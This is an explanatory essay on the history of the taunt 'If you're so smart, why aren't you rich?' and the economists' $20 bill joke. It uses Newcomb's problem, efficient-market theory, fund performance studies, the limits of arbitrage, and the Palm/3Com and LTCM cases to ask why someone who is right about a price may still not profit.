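# "If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?" and the Economists' $20 Bill Joke

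## Where the taunt and the $20 bill joke come from

"If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" is an American taunt, in print since the 1920s. People who use it as an argument infer that someone who lacks money doesn't know what they claim to know. Economists have a joke based on a similar inference. Two economists are out walking when one points to a $20 bill on the pavement. The other says there can't be a bill there, because somebody would have picked it up already. Because nobody has claimed the profit, the second economist infers that it doesn't exist.

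Both inferences assume that people take money when they can see it. The joke relies on a weaker assumption, because only one passer-by among thousands has to notice the bill and pick it up, whereas the taunt assumes that one particular person wanted the money and had the means to get it.

The joke rests on the idea that competition removes easy profits. Suppose wheat sells for $5 a bushel in one town and $6 in the next, and carting it over costs 20 cents. Anyone who notices can make 80 cents a bushel. But each purchase raises the price slightly in the first town, each sale lowers it slightly in the second, and other carters join in when they hear of the profit. Once the gap has shrunk to 20 cents, a newcomer who compares the two prices will find no profit left to make. Buying where the price is too low and selling where it is too high is called arbitrage. It earns a profit and pushes prices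 back towards value.

The free-money heuristic is a rule of thumb that comes from arbitrage: an easy, visible gain is probably not real, because someone would already have taken it. The economist John Kay thinks the man in the joke is right about pavements. People rarely drop banknotes, others soon pick them up, and what looks like a $10 bill is probably litter. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Money On The Ground* (2014), complains that the joke makes fun of a sound point by leaving out how long the bill has been there. A walker may well be the first to see a bill that someone has just dropped, but should start to wonder what is wrong with one that seems to have lain in the middle of Times Square all week.

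### The taunt

The complaint is much older than the wording. In *Politics* (1259a), Aristotle tells a story about Thales of Miletus, a philosopher who lived some two centuries before him. People reproached Thales for being poor and took his poverty as proof that philosophy was useless. One winter, Thales worked out from the stars that the coming olive harvest would be big. He used the little money he had to put deposits on all the olive presses in Miletus and Chios, which he got cheaply because nobody bid against him. At harvest time everybody wanted a press at once, and he rented them out at whatever rate he pleased.

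The usual moral is that philosophers could easily be rich but have other ambitions. Aristotle reports that moral without seeming very impressed by the story. As the mathematician Michael Molinsky points out in *Some Original Sources for Modern Tales of Thales* (2015), popular retellings seldom repeat Aristotle's suspicion that people had pinned the tale on Thales because he was famous for being wise. Aristotle also remarks that the scheme was "nothing but the creation of a monopoly", and he goes straight on to a man in Sicily who bought up all the iron from the iron mines and gained 200 per cent, with no astronomy at all. (Dionysius, the ruler of Syracuse, let him keep the money and told him to leave.)

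Aristotle's remark matters for the taunt because Thales's forecast alone would not have made him rich. If other people in Miletus had read the same stars, they would have bid for the presses too, raising the winter price until there was little left to gain. If he had faced such rivals or lacked cash, he would have stayed poor despite knowing just as much about olives.

The earliest known printed example of the English wording appeared in the *Emmetsburg Democrat*, an Iowa newspaper, on 20 July 1927. It is a comic drawing of a hobo with the caption "If you're so darn smart, why ain't you rich?" and a promise to tell readers the following week how to become the richest man in town. Barry Popik, who collects the histories of American phrases, cites it in *If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?* He writes that the line "possibly emerged from vaudeville", but offers no vaudeville script or review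 as evidence.

People at the time disagreed about how old the phrase was. In January 1932, a columnist in Oil City, Pennsylvania, called it "one of the latest vernacular phrases being bandied about". Six years later, a newspaper in Abilene, Texas, called it an "old adage". In 1957 the cartoonist Bill Mauldin, writing in the *New York Times* about the national attitude to brains, ranked it among the "hoariest bits of repartee" in the language and added that schoolboys still liked it. The 1932 column is the best evidence of the phrase's age, since a columnist is unlikely to present a stale joke as new, and it fits an origin in the 1920s.

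Many readers have credited the line to the Mississippi writer Eudora Welty, who gave it to a small boy at the end of her story "Petrified Man". The story is usually dated to 1941, when her collection *A Curtain of Green* appeared, but the *Southern Review* had printed it in spring 1939, according to the publication note that Margins reproduces on its page for *The Petrified Man*. Both dates are too late for Welty to have coined the phrase. The story is set in a beauty parlour and centres on a $500 reward for identifying a wanted man, which one of the women has missed. The boy, Billy Boy, stomps out through the customers and asks them the question. Bruce Edwards (2022), in *Petrified Man by Eudora Welty*, reads the remark as a child's challenge to the adults' values. A 1943 citation under W. Somerset Maugham's name comes from an anthology he edited, in which the line is Billy Boy's.

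Uses earlier than 1927 may still be found. In a 1999 exchange among students of American English, Popik reported that the phrase was missing from Eric Partridge's dictionary of catch phrases and that the earliest use he had found through a periodicals index was in the *American Economic Review* of May 1971. Ron Butters (1999), in *Updating Partridge's CATCH PHRASES*, replied that Welty had used it around 1940, though he named the wrong story. Later searches moved the earliest known use back another dozen years. Proverb scholars have not helped much, perhaps because of how they define their subject. Charles Clay Doyle and Wolfgang Mieder leave "sarcastic interrogatives" out of their records of modern proverbs.

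The taunt also has a standard retort, "If you're so rich, why aren't you smart?", which economists like to attribute to Paul Cootner, a finance scholar at MIT. In *If you are so smart, why aren't you rich?*, a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, a money manager put the taunt to Cootner in the 1960s, and Cootner replied with the retort. The blog gives no source, and Cootner was not the first to use the retort even if the story is true. Popik found a version in a 1954 issue of *The Reporter*, an American magazine, where a writer repeats a joke about a man who turned "the old Texas gag" around to ask, "If he's so rich, why ain't he smart?"

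The retort implies that if wealth can come from something other than knowledge, being rich is weak evidence that someone is knowledgeable, and not being rich may be weak evidence that they aren't. The same blog gives the example of investment brokers, who can grow rich on fees and commissions while giving bad advice. Economists have since adopted both lines. Deirdre McCloskey named the taunt the "American Question" and built a 1990 book around it. She calls it "the simplest folk skepticism" in a passage that DBx (2020) quotes on the economics blog Cafe Hayek. Andrew Lo used the taunt and the retort as the titles of consecutive chapters in his book *Adaptive Markets*.

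### The joke

The joke about the bill appeared in print later than the taunt. The earliest printing found so far, listed in Popik's *If it were a real $20 bill, someone would have picked it*, is from *The Economist* in 1984. In that version, a student crossing a university quad with a professor spots a five-pound note, and the professor says it can't be one because someone would have picked it up. The $20 version was in print by 1989, in an essay by the Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow in Werner Sichel's collection *The State of Economic Science*. The essay calls the story "a parable widely repeated among economists", so economists had probably been telling it aloud for some time, though how long is unknown.

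Later versions change the amount of money. Textbooks of the 1990s have a $10 bill in a business-school corridor and a $100 bill on the sidewalk. Hendrik Houthakker and Peter Williamson, in a 1996 book on financial markets, credit the Harvard economist James Duesenberry with a version about a quarter. The economist's reasoning also varies. In some versions he denies that anything is there, which is absurd, since his companion is looking at it. In others he concludes that the bill must be counterfeit, which is much more sensible and is the proper form of the free-money heuristic.

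People now tell the joke about the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), the idea that prices fully reflect available information, so no one can expect to beat the market by using that information. The economist Eugene Fama had made the case for the EMH in a well-known 1970 paper. But in the joke's first known printing, in 1984, *The Economist* introduced it as a "rational-expectations joke". In Popik's list, an economist of the "efficient-market type" first appears in 1994, in a textbook by Sharon Oster.

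Rational expectations is a theory about forecasts in the economy at large. Rodney Maddock and Michael Carter (1981), in *A Child's Guide to Rational Expectations*, explain it through a dialogue between two Australian students, Bert and Ernie. Bert says that economists already assume people do the best they can with what they have, and that the new theory extends this assumption to how people gather information and form expectations. If a government always responds to unemployment by printing money, people will come to expect this and raise their wage and price forecasts, and the policy will stop creating jobs.

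Ernie objects that this requires everybody to understand the economy. Bert answers that only some people need the right model, because arbitrage lets them profit at the expense of those with the wrong one, and their trading moves the whole system towards the right answer. Ernie grants that arbitrage has a role, but asks how long the process takes. He reckons that each stage of learning about a new policy could last five years, "by which time we may all be dead". The professor on the quad is funny mostly because he reasons as though this process had already finished, when the student may have arrived in the middle of it.

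### The taunt in philosophy

Philosophers also use the taunt in an argument about what makes a choice rational. The argument concerns Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents as the last round of a game show. The contestant faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already guessed her choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that she would take that box alone.

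A one-boxer looks at what each choice indicates about the contents. People who take one box find the million nine times in ten, so they average $900,000. People who take both find it one time in ten and always collect the $1,000, so they average $101,000. A two-boxer answers that the predictor has already acted, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever is in the opaque box.

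One-boxers then ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. In *Richness and rationality* (2018), the charge is that the two-boxers' theory leads people to make decisions that foreseeably leave them worse off than people who decide some other way. This argument is stronger than the everyday taunt because the problem rules out bad luck, lack of capital and indifference to money as excuses.

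David Lewis, a Princeton philosopher and a two-boxer, replied in 1981 in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. He accepts that the one-boxers have their millions and he has his thousand, but denies that this shows he chose badly. When the two-boxers chose, there was no million in the box for them to take. They are not rich, he writes, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". If someone good at predicting behaviour decides to pay people for being irrational, irrational people will end up with the money.

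Lewis wanted this last point to be one that even a one-boxer would have to admit, but he found that it was not. One-boxers count a choice as rational when it has the higher expected value given what the choice indicates. Let *p* be the probability that the million is there if the contestant takes one box, and *q* the probability if she takes both. Since $1,000 is a thousandth of $1 million, one-boxing is rational by this standard when *p* is greater than *q* + 0.001. Now suppose the predictor announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by this standard.

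- If one-boxing is the irrational choice, the million goes to one-boxers. Then *p* is close to 1 and *q* close to 0, which makes one-boxing rational.
- If two-boxing is the irrational choice, the same thing happens the other way round.
- If the two choices tie, neither is irrational and he never leaves the million. Then the extra $1,000 breaks the tie.

Each case contradicts itself, so nobody could carry out the announcement. By the one-boxers' standard, a large enough foreseeable reward makes the choice it rewards rational, and they can still treat a two-boxer's missing million as evidence of a mistake. Lewis kept his own view and called the result "a standoff".

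## What efficient markets theory says about the bill on the ground

The professor who refuses to look down is a caricature of someone who takes the EMH literally. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, pointed out that nobody could test the bare statement that prices "fully reflect" available information. A researcher first has to know what price would reflect the information properly, and Fama put this in an equation:

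E(pₜ₊₁ | Φₜ) = (1 + E(rₜ₊₁ | Φₜ)) pₜ

Here pₜ is the price of a share today, pₜ₊₁ is its price one period later (with any dividends reinvested), and rₜ₊₁ is the percentage return in between. Φₜ is the information that today's price should reflect, and E( · | Φₜ) is the average outcome expected given that information. So E(rₜ₊₁ | Φₜ) is the normal return, which investors require for holding a share with that much risk.

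Suppose investors use everything known about a company to estimate that its shares will trade at $110 in a year, and they want a 10% return for bearing the risk. The shares should then sell for $100 today. If they sold for $95, buyers could expect a return of almost 16%, and their buying would push the price up until the expected return fell to 10%.

If the equation holds, nobody can expect to use Φ to earn more than the normal return. The excess return, z, is the actual return minus the normal one. Given Φ, the expected value of z is zero for every share, which Fama called a "fair game". If a trading rule uses Φ to decide how much money to put into each share, its expected excess profit is the sum of those amounts, each multiplied by an expected excess return of zero, so it is also zero. The rule may still earn a large excess profit in a particular year, but its user had no reason to expect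 one.

How bold the hypothesis is depends on what goes into Φ. Fama divided the tests into three forms:

- **Weak form:** Φ contains only past prices. If prices reflect these, studying charts of them doesn't pay.
- **Semi-strong form:** Φ contains all obviously public information, such as earnings announcements.
- **Strong form:** Φ contains everything that anyone knows, including company secrets.

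The evidence he reviewed mostly supported the first two forms. Share prices had a slight tendency to rise on the day after a rise, but exploiting it took so many trades that even the lowest commissions would have used up the profit. In a study of 261 large firms, investors had anticipated all but 10 to 15% of the information in annual earnings reports by the month of the announcement. The strong form failed because company insiders knew things that prices didn't reflect, and so did the specialists who ran trading on the New York Stock Exchange, who could see other people's unfilled orders.

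These failures didn't trouble Fama much. He described the EMH as "an extreme null hypothesis" (a default assumption that researchers try to reject) and wrote that he did not expect it to be literally true. He wanted a benchmark so that he could see where it broke down and how badly. Two decades later, in *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1991) called the extreme version "surely false" because it requires information and trading to cost nothing. He thought a weaker version made more economic sense, in which prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on any more of it would not cover the cost. Under this version, a penny can stay on the pavement indefinitely if it isn't worth the effort of picking it up.

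### The joint hypothesis problem

Fama thought the joint hypothesis problem made the EMH harder to test than costs did. The equation contains a normal return, which researchers need a theory of risk to determine. Any test of market efficiency therefore also tests that theory, so a failed test may mean that the market is inefficient or that the theory is wrong.

Suppose a researcher finds that shares in small companies have returned three percentage points a year more than her model of risk predicts. She can't tell from the returns alone whether investors have neglected small companies and left a bill on the ground, or whether small companies carry a risk that her model omits and the three points are normal compensation for bearing it.

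Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, consider this problem as important as the hypothesis itself. They point out that any price can be justified by some model of normal returns, so people who call a price irrational should at least say which models they find plausible and check that none of them explains it. Defenders of the EMH should worry about this too, because they can always attribute an awkward result to a risk that nobody has measured yet. Fama conceded that precise conclusions about how efficient markets are will probably remain impossible. He put most trust in studies that follow a share price over the few days around an announcement. The normal return over a few days is tiny, so the choice of model hardly matters.

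### Whether professionals find the bills

If there are $20 bills on the ground, professional fund managers should be finding them. John Cochrane notes in an article for Chicago Booth that seasoned professionals reliably outperform amateurs in most fields. But doubts about professional stock-pickers are older than the efficient markets hypothesis. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) traces them to Alfred Cowles, who found in 1933 that even the best forecasters' records were probably the result of chance.

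The main study available to Fama in 1970 was Michael Jensen's, which covered 115 American mutual funds from 1955 to 1964. Jensen compared each fund with a mixture of the market index and a riskless asset that carried the same risk. After all costs, 89 of the 115 did worse than the mixture, and the average investor ended the decade with about 15% less than the mixture would have paid. When Jensen ignored the sales commissions that investors paid to buy into a fund, 72 did worse. When he also added back the funds' published expenses, 58 did worse, almost exactly half. Allowing for brokerage costs brought the average gap to within a tenth of a percent of zero, so before costs the managers had picked shares about as well as chance would have. Funds that did well in one period were no more likely to do well in another.

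Later studies disagreed with each other, largely because they used different benchmarks. Fama describes one by Richard Ippolito, who found that 143 funds had beaten the normal return by 0.83% a year between 1965 and 1984. Ippolito used a benchmark built from Treasury bills and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Against that benchmark, anyone who bought and held a basket of smaller companies in those years would have looked skilful. Edwin Elton and colleagues added smaller companies and bonds to the benchmark, and found that funds fell short of it by 1.1% a year over the same period. Fama found their result more believable, but thought that the joint hypothesis problem ruled out strong conclusions from either study.

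S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500, has issued a regular scorecard of active funds since 2002. In the newest, *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026) report that 67% of active funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. A majority have beaten the index in only three of the past 25 years.

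Half a year is a short time. Only 38% of emerging-markets funds trailed their index in the same six months, but 88% trailed it over the ten years to December 2025, according to Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty's *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard*. Over those ten years, 86% of large-company funds trailed the S&P 500 after fees and 78% trailed it before fees, though the two figures aren't perfectly comparable because the before-fees count starts with 605 funds and the other with 937. Fees explain some of the failure, but most of these funds would have trailed even if they had charged nothing.

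A figure of 78% before fees looks worse than chance, partly because of how S&P counts. Ganti explains that S&P counts a fund that closes or merges as a failure and gives a tiny fund the same weight as a giant one. Three finance professors, Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley, recently changed both rules and compared the funds with real index funds, which have costs, instead of the cost-free index. According to the Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026), 43% of the money in active US equity funds beat this benchmark over the five years to 2024. On S&P's method, 15% of the funds came out ahead. The association represents investment advisers, and its Active Managers Council supported the study, but the objections to S&P's counting are reasonable. Even with these changes, more than half the money would have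 done better in an index fund.

The fund-research firm Morningstar (2026) also compares active funds with real passive ones. It found that 36% of active US equity funds survived and beat their average passive rival in the year to June 2026. Among funds that buy large, fast-growing companies, 5% did so over ten years.

A fund manager may know a great deal about a company and still gain nothing by it, because rival managers know the same things and have already traded on them.

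### Mockery or good advice

The economist Scott Sumner asks his students whether the joke about the bill is for or against the EMH. In a 2014 post on Econlib, he admits he isn't sure himself. The joke makes fun of people who believe the EMH is exactly true, but it supports the EMH as a useful theory. Sumner prefers the second reading. He often sees coins and small bills on the ground but has never seen a $100 bill, and the EMH explains why he shouldn't spend his walks looking for one.

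Larry Swedroe, who writes about investing, tells a longer version with a similar moral. The economist's friend picks up the $20 bill, decides this is an easy way to make a living, and quits his job to search for more. A year later the economist finds him lying on the same street in filthy clothes, having never found another bill.

The friend and the professor make opposite mistakes. The EMH is a good reason not to expect to find bills, so it counts against giving up a job to look for them. But it gives little reason to deny that a bill in plain view is real. The fair-game result allows for lucky finds, and under the version of the hypothesis that allows for costs, the professor should bend down, since checking takes almost no effort. He could justify refusing only by taking the extreme version literally, which Fama did not do.

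The professor would have a better case if the bill were a share. Anyone can pick up a banknote and look at it, but a buyer who finds a share that looks cheap can't easily tell whether other investors have made a mistake or are worried about a risk she has missed. One of Sumner's readers on Econlib rewrote the punchline along these lines, with the second professor warning the first that he will be taking on a lot of hidden risk if he picks up the bill.

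### Why some bills must remain

The professor's logic also has a flaw. If everybody reasoned as he does, nobody would bend down, and the bill would still be there. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) makes a similar argument about prices, known as the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox. If prices revealed all costly information, no one would pay to gather it, so prices could not reveal it.

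Their model has a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset pays θ + ε, where θ is the part of the payoff that research can discover and ε is the part nobody can know in advance. All traders start alike, and each decides whether to pay a cost *c* to learn θ. Those who pay buy more of the asset when θ is high, which pushes up its price.

The other traders see only the price, but they have learned from experience how prices relate to payoffs, so they treat a high price as a sign that θ is high. They can't be certain, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and the price may be high only because little of the asset was for sale. Economists call this random variation noise.

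Each extra informed trader makes being informed less valuable. When more people trade on θ, their trades move the price more, so traders who haven't paid for the information can learn more about θ from the price. Informed traders also profit by buying from uninformed traders when the price is too low and selling to them when it is too high. As more traders become informed, each has fewer uninformed traders to profit from. The number of informed traders settles where the information is worth just what it costs, *c*.

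If the supply were fixed, there would be no noise, and even a few informed traders would make the price reveal θ exactly. Each of them could then save *c* by reading θ off the price like everybody else, so they would all stop paying. But then the price would contain no information about θ, and any trader could gain by paying *c*, provided that *c* isn't too high. The market therefore has no equilibrium. Grossman and Stiglitz also show that trade falls toward zero as the noise does, because traders then hold almost identical beliefs and have little reason to trade.

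With noise in the model, they could calculate how much information stays out of the price. Let ρ² be the squared correlation between the price and θ. It is 1 if the price reveals θ completely and 0 if it reveals nothing, so 1 − ρ² is the share of the variation in θ that the price does not reveal. Let *a* measure how much traders dislike risk, and let *n* be the quality of the information, measured as the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε.

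A trader who has paid for θ is uncertain only about ε. A trader who relies on the price is also uncertain about the hidden part of θ, which makes the variance he faces 1 + *n*(1 − ρ²) times as large. Given the attitude to risk that Grossman and Stiglitz assume, paying and not paying are equally attractive when that ratio equals e^(2ac). Rearranging gives

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

The formula holds whenever some traders pay for the information and others don't. With *a* = 1 and *n* = 1, traders can discover half of the variation in the payoff through research. If the information costs 0.05, about 10.5% of it stays out of the price, since e^0.1 − 1 is about 0.105. If it costs 0.10, about 22% stays out. At a cost of about 0.35, nobody pays, and the price contains no information about θ.

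The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula. More noise makes the price harder to read, which makes knowing θ more valuable, so more traders pay to learn it, and the two effects cancel exactly. If the standard deviation of the random supply doubles, the share of traders who pay also doubles, and the price is as informative as before.

In 1970, Fama listed free information among the sufficient conditions for an efficient market. Grossman and Stiglitz replied that free information was also a necessary condition, though they wanted to "redefine the Efficient Markets notion, not destroy it". Fama later agreed with them about the cost of information, and cited their paper when he called the extreme version of the efficient markets hypothesis false.

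He also thought their model fitted some of the evidence. Value Line, an investment research firm, sorts shares into ranked groups. When it promoted a share from its second group to its top one, the price rose over three days by 0.7% if the company was among the largest and by 5.18% if it was among the smallest. Researching small companies may cost more relative to the potential gain, so fewer people do it and more information remains to be found. But it is harder to profit from underpriced shares than to spot them. From 1984 to mid-1990, Value Line's top-ranked shares returned 16.9% a year on paper, against 15.2% for a broad market index, while the firm's own fund specialising in those shares made 12.7%.

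Bond fund managers may be a better example of searchers who earn their pay. Ganti and colleagues found that over the ten years to December 2025, 38% of bond mutual funds trailed their indices before fees and 73% trailed them after fees. This would happen if managers found some bills and kept them as their fee, although they may instead have held riskier bonds than those in the index. Stock fund managers fit the model less well because most trail their indices even before fees. Using older figures, Fama suggested that fund managers were spending more on research and trading than they gained from it.

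Some bills must stay on the pavement to pay the people who look for them. In the model, this pay only just covers the cost of their research, so informed traders end up no better off on average than traders who did none. They can therefore know something that the price doesn't fully reveal and still not get rich from it.

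## Why someone who is right about a price may not get rich

An investor can also know for certain, at no cost, that a price is wrong and still lose money betting against it. In textbook arbitrage this can't happen, because the trader buys and sells at the same moment, which takes no capital and carries no risk. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows how even a very simple trade can require capital and carry risk.

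"The Limits of Arbitrage" gives the example of two identical contracts to deliver German government bonds on the same date. The contract costs DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt, so a trader buys in London and sells in Frankfurt. She doesn't receive the DM5,000 difference straight away, and she has to deposit DM6,500 with the two exchanges as security. If both prices move to DM242,500, she collects DM2,500 from each exchange and gets her deposit back. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, the exchange there charges her DM5,000 at once. The two prices must eventually meet, so she will profit if she can find the money to keep the trade open until then. If she can't, she has to close it at a loss.

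Real arbitrageurs usually have to raise money from other people. A few specialists do most of the trading, on behalf of banks, endowments and wealthy individuals who understand little about the markets involved. Economists call the costs and risks that stop traders from correcting a price they know is wrong the "limits of arbitrage". A survey by Gromb and Vayanos lists risk, the cost of short selling, limits on borrowing and limits on the capital that traders can raise, which are the subject of Shleifer and Vishny's model.

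### Losing clients as the bargain improves

The model has three dates and one asset, whose true value is V. Arbitrageurs know V, but their clients don't. Noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, are too pessimistic on the first date and may become more so on the second. On the third date everybody learns V and the price is sure to equal it, so an arbitrageur who buys below V and holds until then can't lose.

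Let S be the amount by which pessimism reduces what noise traders spend on the asset, and let F be the arbitrageurs' funds. There is one unit of the asset, so its price equals the total amount that people spend on it. If the arbitrageurs invest everything they have,

p = V − S + F

If V = 1, S₁ = 0.3 and F₁ = 0.2, the price on the first date is 0.90, and arbitrageurs who buy at that price stand to make 11%.

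Now suppose that pessimism deepens on the second date, to S₂ = 0.4. If the arbitrageurs still had 0.2 to invest, the price would be 0.80. But the asset they already hold has lost value, and their clients respond to the loss by withdrawing money:

F₂ = F₁ − aF₁(1 − p₂/p₁)

The part in brackets is the fractional loss on the asset, and *a* is the clients' sensitivity to losses. If *a* is 1, the funds shrink only by the loss. If *a* is 1.2, clients withdraw a further 20 cents for every dollar lost.

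The price and the arbitrageurs' funds depend on each other, so we have to solve the two equations together. They become p₂ = 0.6 + F₂ and F₂ = 0.2 − 0.24(1 − p₂/0.9), which give a price of about 0.764 and funds of about 0.164. Anyone who buys at this price is certain to make 31%, almost three times the earlier return, but the arbitrageurs have 18% less money to buy with. They even have to sell, reducing their holding from 0.222 units to 0.214. Their selling makes the fall worse, and in this example each extra cent of pessimism lowers the price by almost 1.4 cents.

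It is reasonable for clients to trust a manager less after a loss. Arbitrageurs keep their methods secret so that rivals can't copy them, so clients have little to judge them by except past returns, and a loss could be due to either bad luck or a lack of ability. The clients are reasoning much like someone who uses the taunt, and when they act on their doubts by withdrawing their money, the manager loses the capital he needed to prove them wrong.

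Shleifer and Vishny think something like this happened with American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. As the shares fell, many investors who specialised in cheap stocks bought heavily. When the shares kept falling, many of them lost most of the money they managed and had to sell. Bank shares later did very well, but many of their funds didn't survive long enough to benefit.

An arbitrageur who foresees this danger may hold some cash back. In the example, a dollar invested on the first date ends up as $1.11 whether or not the price falls in between. A dollar kept in cash stays at $1 if the price recovers on the second date, but grows to $1.31 if the price falls to 0.764 and the arbitrageur buys then. Holding cash therefore loses 11 cents in the first case and gains 20 cents in the second, so it is more profitable on average when the chance of a further fall exceeds about 36% (Shleifer and Vishny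 give 0.35). If the chance is 50%, arbitrageurs invest only 0.174 of their 0.2 on the first date. The first price is then 0.874 instead of 0.90, which is further below the true value, but if pessimism deepens, the second price falls only to 0.777 instead of 0.764.

### An earlier model without clients

Clients play no part in an earlier model by De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*. Two assets pay the same fixed dividend, *r*, forever. One always costs 1, while the price of the other moves with the opinions of noise traders. Sophisticated investors know that the two assets are worth the same, but they buy when young and must sell when old, at whatever price the market then sets. If the noise traders are right on average, the price is

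pₜ = 1 + μρₜ/(1 + r) − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²)

Here μ is the share of traders who are noise traders, ρₜ is how much they currently overestimate the next price, σ² is the variance of that error, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. The last term is a discount for noise trader risk, the danger that noise traders' opinions will become more mistaken before the investor has to sell. If half the traders are noise traders, σ is 0.1, *r* is 0.05 and γ is 1, the asset costs about 0.91 even on a day when the noise traders make no error.

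These sophisticated investors hold back because they dislike risk and have to sell soon, but they buy more when the price falls further. Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs don't mind risk and are willing to wait, but may be forced to sell when the price falls. The two models also differ on which pricing errors can last. In De Long and colleagues' model, noise traders must be wrong about the market as a whole, because investors could otherwise spread their bets over many assets and ignore the risk in each. Shleifer and Vishny's specialists trade in only a few assets, so an error in the price of one can ruin them.

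De Long and colleagues also found that noise traders can earn more on average than investors who recognize the mispricing. Noise traders who are too optimistic hold more of the risky asset, and its price is low partly because of the risk they create. Because the people who get rich in such a market may be the ones who are wrong, this finding somewhat supports the retort that economists credit to Cootner.

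### Palm and 3Com

On 2 March 2000, 3Com, a company that sold computer network systems, offered the public 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made hand-held computers. It planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share. It should have cost even more, since 3Com also had other profitable businesses and over $10 a share in cash and securities.

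Palm closed its first day at $95.06, which meant that 3Com should have been worth at least $145 a share, but 3Com closed at $81.81. Lamont and Thaler (2003) point out in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* that investors were valuing the rest of 3Com at minus $63 a share, or about minus $22 billion in all. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* discussed the anomaly the next day, but the implied value was still negative on the 47th day of trading.

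The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, which means borrowing Palm shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return to the lender. But hardly anyone could borrow the shares, because the brokers and institutions that controlled much of the supply had generally agreed not to lend them immediately after the sale. At the first count, short sellers had sold the equivalent of 19% of the publicly traded shares. This rose to 45% a month later and 148% in July, which is possible because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it out again. The mispricing shrank as the number of borrowed shares grew.

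Traders could also bet against Palm with options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares later at a fixed price, but option prices already reflected the error. On 17 March, when Palm's shares cost $55.25, a trader who used options to bet against them was in effect selling at about $39, which left almost no profit. Lamont found a few options that were still mispriced and made money on them, but he and Thaler suspect there was little more to be made.

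In March 2000, Palm's shares were plainly overpriced, but the error was close to inexploitable, meaning that almost nobody was in a position to profit from correcting it. The efficient-market hypothesis (EMH) was wrong in implying that the price was accurate, but right that knowing about the error would help almost nobody beat the market. A newspaper reader who said Palm was overpriced was right, and if asked "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?", she could have answered that no one would lend her the shares to sell short.

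The case fits Shleifer and Vishny's model only loosely. Palm was overpriced, whereas the asset in their model is underpriced, and the planned distribution of shares removed most of the risk of waiting. Lamont and Thaler attribute the mispricing far more to the difficulty of short selling than to a shortage of capital.

Short selling also seems to matter for less extreme errors. *The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Chu, Hirshleifer and Ma, 2020) uses a natural experiment in which US regulators relaxed restrictions on short selling for a nearly random set of shares. Among those shares, 11 well-known anomalies, which are patterns in returns that standard theories of risk don't explain, became weaker. If the patterns had only been normal compensation for bearing risk, easier short selling should have made little difference.

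### Long-Term Capital Management

For several years, the partners of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that began trading in 1994, had a good answer to the taunt. Their leader, John Meriwether, was reputed to be the best bond trader of his generation, and two other partners, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997. The fund returned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996.

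One of LTCM's trades involved Royal Dutch and Shell, two companies that split the income of a single oil group 60:40. Their share prices should have kept the same ratio, but in 1997 Royal Dutch was about 8% too expensive. LTCM sold it short and bought Shell. MacKenzie reports in *Arbitrage* that the gap passed 17% at times during the crisis of 1998 and closed in the spring of 2001.

By then LTCM had lost its position. When Russia defaulted on some of its debt in August 1998, investors everywhere rushed into safe assets they could sell quickly, and most of the fund's trades lost money at the same time. Its capital, $4.8 billion at the start of the year, fell from $4.1 billion to $2.3 billion in August alone, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). The fund held over $125 billion in assets,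 bought mostly with borrowed money.

On 2 September, Meriwether faxed his investors to report the loss and invite them to put in more money. He wrote that the opportunities were "among the best that LTCM has ever seen". An arbitrageur on the second date of Shleifer and Vishny's model would truthfully say this, but a manager with bad judgement might say it too. The fax was on the internet within minutes. Hurricane bonds, a few of which LTCM owned, fell 20% that day, although hurricanes had not become more likely. Banks on the other side of the fund's trades demanded as much collateral as they could get. Three weeks later, 14 firms put in $3.6 billion and took 90% of the fund, leaving the original owners with a stake worth about a tenth of its recent value. The new owners finished selling off the portfolio in December 1999, more than a year before the gap between Royal Dutch and Shell closed.

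LTCM's trading partners did the damage by demanding collateral. Its clients had committed their money for at least three years, so their withdrawals weren't the cause. Shleifer and Vishny had expected creditors to matter at least as much as clients, but their model fits LTCM's imitators better. MacKenzie argues that many banks and hedge funds had copied LTCM's trades, and that when nervous managers and clients made them sell, they pushed prices further against everyone who was left. LTCM's trades had a correlation of 0.1 or less before the crisis, and the fund had allowed for 0.3 to be safe, but the correlation rose to about 0.7.

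LTCM's partners were right about Shell, but they misjudged how long they could wait before the fund ran out of money. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that the fund's models had underestimated its risks and the effect of its own trades on the market.

### Whether other traders can step in

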